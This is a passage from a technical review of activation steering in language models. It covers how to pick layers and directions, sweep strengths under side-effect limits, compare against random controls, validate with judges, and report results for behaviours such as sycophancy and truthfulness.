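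But a change can persist through the later layers and still have little effect on the model's output. In Whisper, a similar intervention raised the share of recordings that the probe assigned to the target group from 5.1% to 96.5% at the final layer, yet the word error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points. Running probes on later layers during steering can therefore show whether steering failed because the change was lost, but it can't confirm that steering worked.

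Differences in activation scale are less likely to explain Wang and colleagues' result, because they set the length of the added vector to 12% of the activation's length at each layer and the peaks for reading and steering still differed. Scale is a more serious concern in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, where the main tests used a strength of 1 at every layer. If the mean difference were 20% as long as a typical activation at one layer and 4% at another, the same strength would add a vector five times as large, relative to the activations, at the layer with the longer mean difference. A good layer could then look poor because it was tested at the wrong strength.

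The best layers for reading a behaviour and for steering it probably differ partly because reading scores change little near their peak. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy peaked at layer 27, but it had reached 95% of that peak by layer 20, where steering worked best. Choosing the earliest layer with near-peak accuracy, instead of the peak layer itself, would therefore have given a good layer to steer.

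### Multiple-choice answers and free text

Multiple-choice tests could make layer scores look better than they are, because the researcher reads the activation at the answer letter and then scores the same kind of letter after steering. In a written reply, the effect of steering has many tokens in which to fade or damage the text. Hundia and colleagues tested this by repeating their comparison with free text. They had each model write replies under system prompts that asked for the behaviour or its opposite, built steering vectors from those replies, and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the steered replies. They also discarded steering strengths at which too many replies stopped being fluent.

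| Where they read the activations | Share of the best gain, top layer | Share of the best gain, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter (multiple choice) | 83% | 97% |
| Average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

These are medians over the models and behaviours. Free text did not in itself make *d*′ worse for choosing a layer, but the token position mattered a lot. With vectors from the last token of the reply, steering Qwen3.5-9B at the layer with the highest *d*′ raised the sycophancy score from 0.39 to 0.46. The best of the three highest-ranked layers reached 0.52, and the best layer overall reached 0.84. Bajwa and Poesio got their best results for sycophancy from the last token, so a position that works well in one dataset can work poorly for choosing a layer in another.

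A score that is good enough to rank layers may still be unreliable for checking single replies. Hundia and colleagues used the same measurements to try to tell whether steering had worked on an individual example, based on the reply's position along the mean difference. In multiple-choice tests, this worked almost perfectly for three behaviours and hardly at all for sycophancy and survival instinct. In free text, the results were inconsistent across behaviours, models and token positions.

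### Conflicts and differences in task

Hundia and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Nguyen and colleagues. Both groups steered with mean differences on multiple-choice persona questions and used almost the same separation score, but one found that the score identifies good layers and the other found it no better than chance. Both results could be right if steering at random layers also achieves much of the possible gain. The difference could also come from the steering strength, which Hundia and colleagues tuned for each layer, or from the choice of models and behaviours. Comparing layers chosen by *d*′ with random and middle layers, with the strength tuned for each one, would separate these possibilities.

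The best depth for steering varies between experiments, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' general recommendation to steer any model at a depth of about 0.5 to 0.75 instead of following a probe. Steering against sycophancy worked best at layers 6 to 10 of 32 (a depth of 0.19 to 0.32) in Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, while Billa's best layers were at a depth of 0.88 to 0.96. Billa's result differs at least partly because the task was to change the next word rather than the mood of a whole passage. The sycophancy result is more direct evidence against the recommendation, because it also concerns a broad behaviour in an ordinary transformer.

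The findings on probes conflict less than they seem to. Bourrel and colleagues used labels for an attribute of the speaker to try to change something else, and Billa's probes had very unequal classes. Neither result is strong evidence about a balanced dataset whose labels describe the behaviour to be steered. Wang and colleagues' result is more relevant because they read and steered the same emotions. It suggests that steering at the single layer where the behaviour can be read best is risky, even when the profile as a whole carries some information.

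Scoring layers by *d*′ may also make sense when the steering vector is the mean difference, because *d*′ measures separation along the vector that the researcher will add. Canonical correlation can be high because of a quite different direction, which the intervention never uses. None of these studies compared the two scores on the same steering runs, so this argument is untested.

A score saves more work when layers take longer to test directly. Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, which learns from trial steering runs which layers to use for each prompt. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% and took 15.9 minutes for all six tasks, while TopoSteer averaged 78.9% and took 8.4 minutes. Part of W2S-Multi's advantage may come from adapting to each prompt, but it took only a few minutes longer because each answer was a single word. When a judge must grade long replies, testing only the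 three layers with the highest *d*′ saves far more work. Testing one or two randomly chosen layers as well adds little work and shows whether the score has improved the choice.

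## Choosing a direction and validating the intervention

After shortlisting layers, a researcher still has to choose which vector to add at them and how strongly. The layer search already supplies two candidate vectors, one from the raw cross-covariance and one from canonical correlation. With a 0/1 label, these are the mean difference and Fisher's discriminant, respectively.

### Mean difference or discriminant

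The two directions can differ a lot when activation coordinates share noise. In the earlier example of correlated noise, the mean difference *m* is (1, 0) and the within-class covariance *W* has 1s on its diagonal and 0.9s elsewhere, so the discriminant is

*W*⁻¹*m* = (1, −0.9) / 0.19 ≈ (5.3, −4.7)

The squared separation *d*′² is 1 along the mean difference and 5.3 along the discriminant. For normally distributed classes of equal size, using the discriminant would raise the accuracy of a linear rule from 69% to 87%.

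The discriminant's use of the second coordinate helps it read the behaviour but may make it worse for steering. Adding the discriminant lowers the second coordinate by 0.9 for every unit added to the first, although the classes do not differ in the second coordinate. Its cosine similarity with the mean difference is only 0.74. The step is also unusual because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together. To close the gap of 1 between the classes in the first coordinate, a step along the mean difference needs a Mahalanobis length of 2.3, while a step along the discriminant needs 4.2. Later layers may respond unpredictably to such rare combinations of values.

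Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain the difference with an argument from brain imaging. A probe's weights are a filter that combines coordinates to read the label, while the mean difference is a pattern that describes how activations change with the label. Multiplying the filter by the covariance gives the pattern. In the example, *W* times (1, −0.9) is (0.19, 0), which points along the mean difference.

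The two vectors coincide when the within-class spread is the same in every direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) adds that the vectors stay close if the regularised spread does not vary too much between directions.

With three or more classes, a singular vector may mix several contrasts. So a researcher who wants to reduce sycophantic agreement without reducing genuine agreement should use the difference between the averages for those two classes.

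### The best directions for reading and for steering

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between the two candidates:

(*W* + λ*I*)⁻¹*m*, scaled to length 1

This is the ridge regularisation described earlier, which gives the mean difference at large λ. They express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because τ ranges from about 0.01 in their Llama model to 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. They had fewer examples than coordinates, so *W* had no inverse and small λ did not give the exact Fisher discriminant.

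The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each tested at a layer about 44% of the way through. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of a true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after the start of a Yelp review followed by the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

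A fair comparison must also account for steering strength, since any direction can have a larger effect when applied more strongly. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same level of side effect rather than the same vector length. They measured the side effect as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference, between the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering after 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They set the limit at the KL divergence that the mean difference caused when its length was 10% of the activation's, or 1% in Gemma. They then tried six strengths for each direction and interpolated to find its effect at that limit.

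In the table, each range of λ includes every value whose result was within one standard error of the best. The last three columns give steering effects relative to the mean difference. For the last two columns, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept and model | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at chosen λ | Effect at chosen λ, matched texts |
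|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

Directions closer to the mean difference worked better for steering in all six cases. The mean difference itself was a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best direction.

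This result is largely what we would expect if the behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along the mean difference. The directions that read best had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the side-effect limit allowed them only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength, so multiplying the two gives a weak predicted effect. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher in every case, although the predictions were too low for Gemma and for some sentiment results.

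Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of 14. Steering favoured the mean-difference end more than reading did in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where adding the mean difference did not make true answers more likely. In 55 of the 59, the best ranges for reading and steering did not overlap. The 60 combinations are not independent, and at a few layers steering had so little effect that the best λ for steering means little. But the pattern also held when they used the same text format for reading and steering. They also tried rotating activations towards the direction instead of adding it, and the pattern held in the four cases where rotation reached the side-effect limit.

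The advantage of intermediate directions over the mean difference is less stable. For sentiment, the gain was 27% to 56% in the main experiment, largely because the directions were computed on whole reviews but used to steer short prompts. With matched texts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma arose mainly because the mean difference became much weaker with matched texts. Intermediate directions also did better for truthfulness at some other layers. The mean difference is therefore a good default, but adding λ = 10τ and λ = 100τ to the sweep takes little extra compute and may find a better direction.

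The depth sweep also shows why every shortlisted layer needs its own steering test. In Llama, truthfulness was almost as readable at layer 28 (AUROC 0.937) as at layer 10 (0.946), but the effect of steering fell about 40-fold, from 0.455 to 0.011. For sentiment, steering was much stronger at layer 28 than at layer 10. The effects are not exactly comparable because the side-effect limit differed between layers, but the drop for truthfulness is too large to ignore.

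The two kinds of direction were closer in effectiveness for a third concept, whether the model can reach a correct answer to a factual question. The probe direction was 73% to 100% as effective as the mean difference at making models decline questions to which they would otherwise have given varying wrong answers. A steering vector also needs to be retested in each new model. When Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment between models, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while mean differences had 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own mean differences.

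### When the mean difference is a poor choice

The mean difference can carry confounds such as topic and style, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* proposes a correction for data with several classes. It subtracts the average of all the class averages from the target class's average activation, then keeps only the directions along which the target's activations lie further from that common average than the other classes' do. In the topic-imbalance test described earlier, the corrected vector kept 88% of its steering score, compared with 54% for the uncorrected one. The correction also beat the plain mean difference in all 12 combinations of model and task, though part of that advantage comes from tuning two extra settings for each concept.

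The mean difference can also be computed from the wrong tokens. Bajwa and Poesio found that it steered better than logistic regression for deception and for awareness of high-stakes situations. For sycophancy, a logistic regression that learned which tokens to weight did best on their main measure. But the only mean difference they used for steering was averaged over whole replies, not taken from the last token, so the result may reflect the choice of tokens more than the choice of method.

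### Sweeping layers and strengths

The measure used to choose a steering layer should match what the researcher wants to change. Bajwa and Poesio chose their detection layer by cross-validated AUROC and their steering layers by a causal measure. They added the mean difference while the model read a conversation without the behaviour, then asked the model whether the behaviour was present. The measure is the shift towards "yes", as a fraction of the normal gap between conversations without and with the behaviour. They steered at the five consecutive layers with the largest total shift:

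| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11 to 15 |
| High-stakes awareness | 20 | 6 to 10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6 to 10 |

This measure reflects how the model judges a text, which can change differently from how the model itself behaves. On maths questions, adding the sycophancy vector at strength 1 moved the yes/no measure the wrong way, to −0.92, but a language-model judge's sycophancy score for the model's own replies rose from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10, while coherence fell to 4.17. So layers 6 to 10 are the best block for changing the model's judgement of sycophancy, but may not be the best for changing its own behaviour.

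Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, chose a layer of Gemma-3-4B from generated text instead. A judge, blind to how each text was produced, picked out the texts that showed the target behaviour. A layer passed only if the judge picked the steered texts more often than chance, after correction for testing many layers. From the band of layers that passed, they chose layer 16 of 34. If each trial paired one steered text with one unsteered text, the judge would need to be right in at least 15 of 20 trials for *p* < 0.05 before correction. The test does not depend on the judge's scale, but it shows only that steering has a visible effect. Researchers still have to measure how large the effect is and how much damage steering does.

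In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used a two-stage sweep for seven behaviours in four models. Raj first tried every layer at strengths −1 and 1, then tested nine layers around the best one at eight strengths from −2 to 2. In a 32-layer model, this takes about 120 steered runs per behaviour. A shortlist from a layer score can replace the first stage, which accounts for most of the savings Hundia and colleagues reported. Raj chose the layer with the largest combined gain from increasing and decreasing the behaviour. A researcher who only wants to reduce sycophancy should count only the reduction, and should test it on prompts where the unsteered model is sycophantic. Bajwa and Poesio tested only prompts without the behaviour, and negative strengths had no consistent effect on those prompts.

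The sweep needs three separate sets of examples: one to compute the vector, one to choose the layer and strength, and one to measure the final result. Raj used 900, 300 and 300 examples for sycophancy. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points with 300 test questions. With the 50 questions that Hundia and colleagues used, it is 5.7 points, which is too large to distinguish neighbouring layers.

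Strengths must also be comparable across layers and models, so Raj reports each strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the layer's activations.

### Limits on side effects

The researcher should limit how much the intervention may degrade the text before choosing its strength, or the sweep will tend to select strengths that are too high. Ong and colleagues accepted only strengths at which every sampled text remained usable. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the unsteered model, could rise by at most 20%, and the text had to pass a check for repetition.

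Raj limited the loss of general ability, measured by accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge, science and common sense. Steering at a given strength was acceptable only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed above −1, −3 or −5 percentage points on every test. Raj then froze each chosen setting and checked both the behaviour and the accuracy on new questions:

| Allowed loss | Settings with steering, out of 56 | Settings that passed both checks |
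|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The average behavioural gain was nearly the same on the validation data (0.125) and the test data (0.124). Most failures came from the accuracy check, and some of these may have occurred because there were too few questions. If steering corrects 30 of 1,500 answers and makes 30 others wrong, the average loss is zero, but the confidence interval for the change in accuracy still extends to about −1 point. A limit of 1 point therefore requires tests with more questions.

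An intervention that passes these tests can still harm other abilities. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the fall was clear in only 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%. The final check should include at least one ability that was not used to choose the strength.

Steering often changes other behaviours. Ong and colleagues steered up to 52 behaviours in each of three models and scored the replies for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. In a small control, random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, so the researcher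 has to measure the behaviours that matter. For example, a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction does not show that steering leaves refusal unchanged.

### Random directions, middle layers and a full sweep

An intervention should beat a random push that disturbs the model equally. Vectors of the same length can disturb it by very different amounts, so Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, adjusted each control vector until it caused the same KL divergence on neutral prompts as the real one. They tested a vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B with three kinds of control, 320 vectors of each:

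| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the real vector (effect 4.23) | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random direction among the eight with the most variance | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Contrast pairs with randomly flipped labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

Fully random directions are an easy control to beat, because in thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to the real vector. Flipping labels keeps the structure of the data but often gives a vector close to the original. If most differences within pairs lie near one line, their average stays near that line however many signs the researcher flips. All four controls that beat the real vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with it, so their success is weak evidence that the effect is unrelated to sycophancy. Luo and colleagues recommend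 publishing these cosines alongside the comparison.

The chosen layer should also be compared with a middle layer and one or two random layers, with the intervention at each tuned under the same side-effect limit. A full sweep of the layers for at least one behaviour and model then shows how much weaker the best effect from the shortlist is than the best effect from any layer.

### One layer or a block

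Steering at several layers can help or hurt. In *First-Order Steering* (2026), steering at all layers instead of one raised the average score for following the intended behaviour from 64.7% to 81.2% in a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% in a Gemma model, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in a Mistral model. Steering at a few well-chosen layers may work better than steering at one or all of them. For one prompt in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), steering at all 32 layers raised the probability of the target answer from 8% to 16%, while steering at layers 19 to 21 raised it to 100%. A single prompt shows only that steering at more layers can be worse.

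The vectors added across a block also accumulate in the residual stream, so adding a vector at five layers can move the final activation up to about five times as far as adding it at one. Bajwa and Poesio computed a separate direction for each layer in the block, which allows for changes in the representation with depth. A fair test tunes the strength separately for the block and for its best single layer, then compares the two at the same level of side effects.

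### Free text and the judge

Results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to written replies. Raj had the models write replies at the 3-point limit and used a language model to score them from 0 to 4 for the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | No steering | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

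Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it. Raj also excluded 12 of 288 sets of replies because at least one reply in each never ended, a failure that a multiple-choice test cannot reveal.

Steering also tends to weaken on new subject matter. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on politics, and vice versa. Among the nine settings where steering had clearly worked on the original subject, the median effect on the new subject was 46.5% of the original effect.

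These scores depend on the judge, and a judge that works for one behaviour may fail for another. In Ong and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between the judge and one human rater ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across 15 behaviours and met their standard of 0.70 for only four. Luo and colleagues' automatic judge failed its check against human ratings. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, however, 23 human raters ranked five methods in the same order as the judge. A researcher should therefore have people rate a sample of steered and unsteered replies for the behaviour being studied, without telling them which are which.

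### What to report

Other researchers can judge a steering result if the report includes:

1. **Direction.** The formula, any regularisation, the examples and the token position.
2. **Layers.** The full profile of scores, the layers tested, the measure that decided between them, and the number of settings tried.
3. **Strength.** The length of the added vector relative to the layer's activations, the tokens that received it, and the KL divergence on neutral text.
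4. **Effect.** The result on untouched test data with a confidence interval, next to the unsteered model.
5. **Comparisons.** The results for random directions, a middle layer, random layers and any full sweep, with the cosine similarity between each control vector and the real one.
6. **Damage.** The limit set in advance, the abilities and behaviours tested, and which of them influenced the choice of strength.
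7. **Free text.** The judge's instructions, its agreement with people, sample replies, and the number of replies excluded.
8. **Failures.** The behaviours and models for which no setting met the limit, or for which the chosen setting failed on new data.
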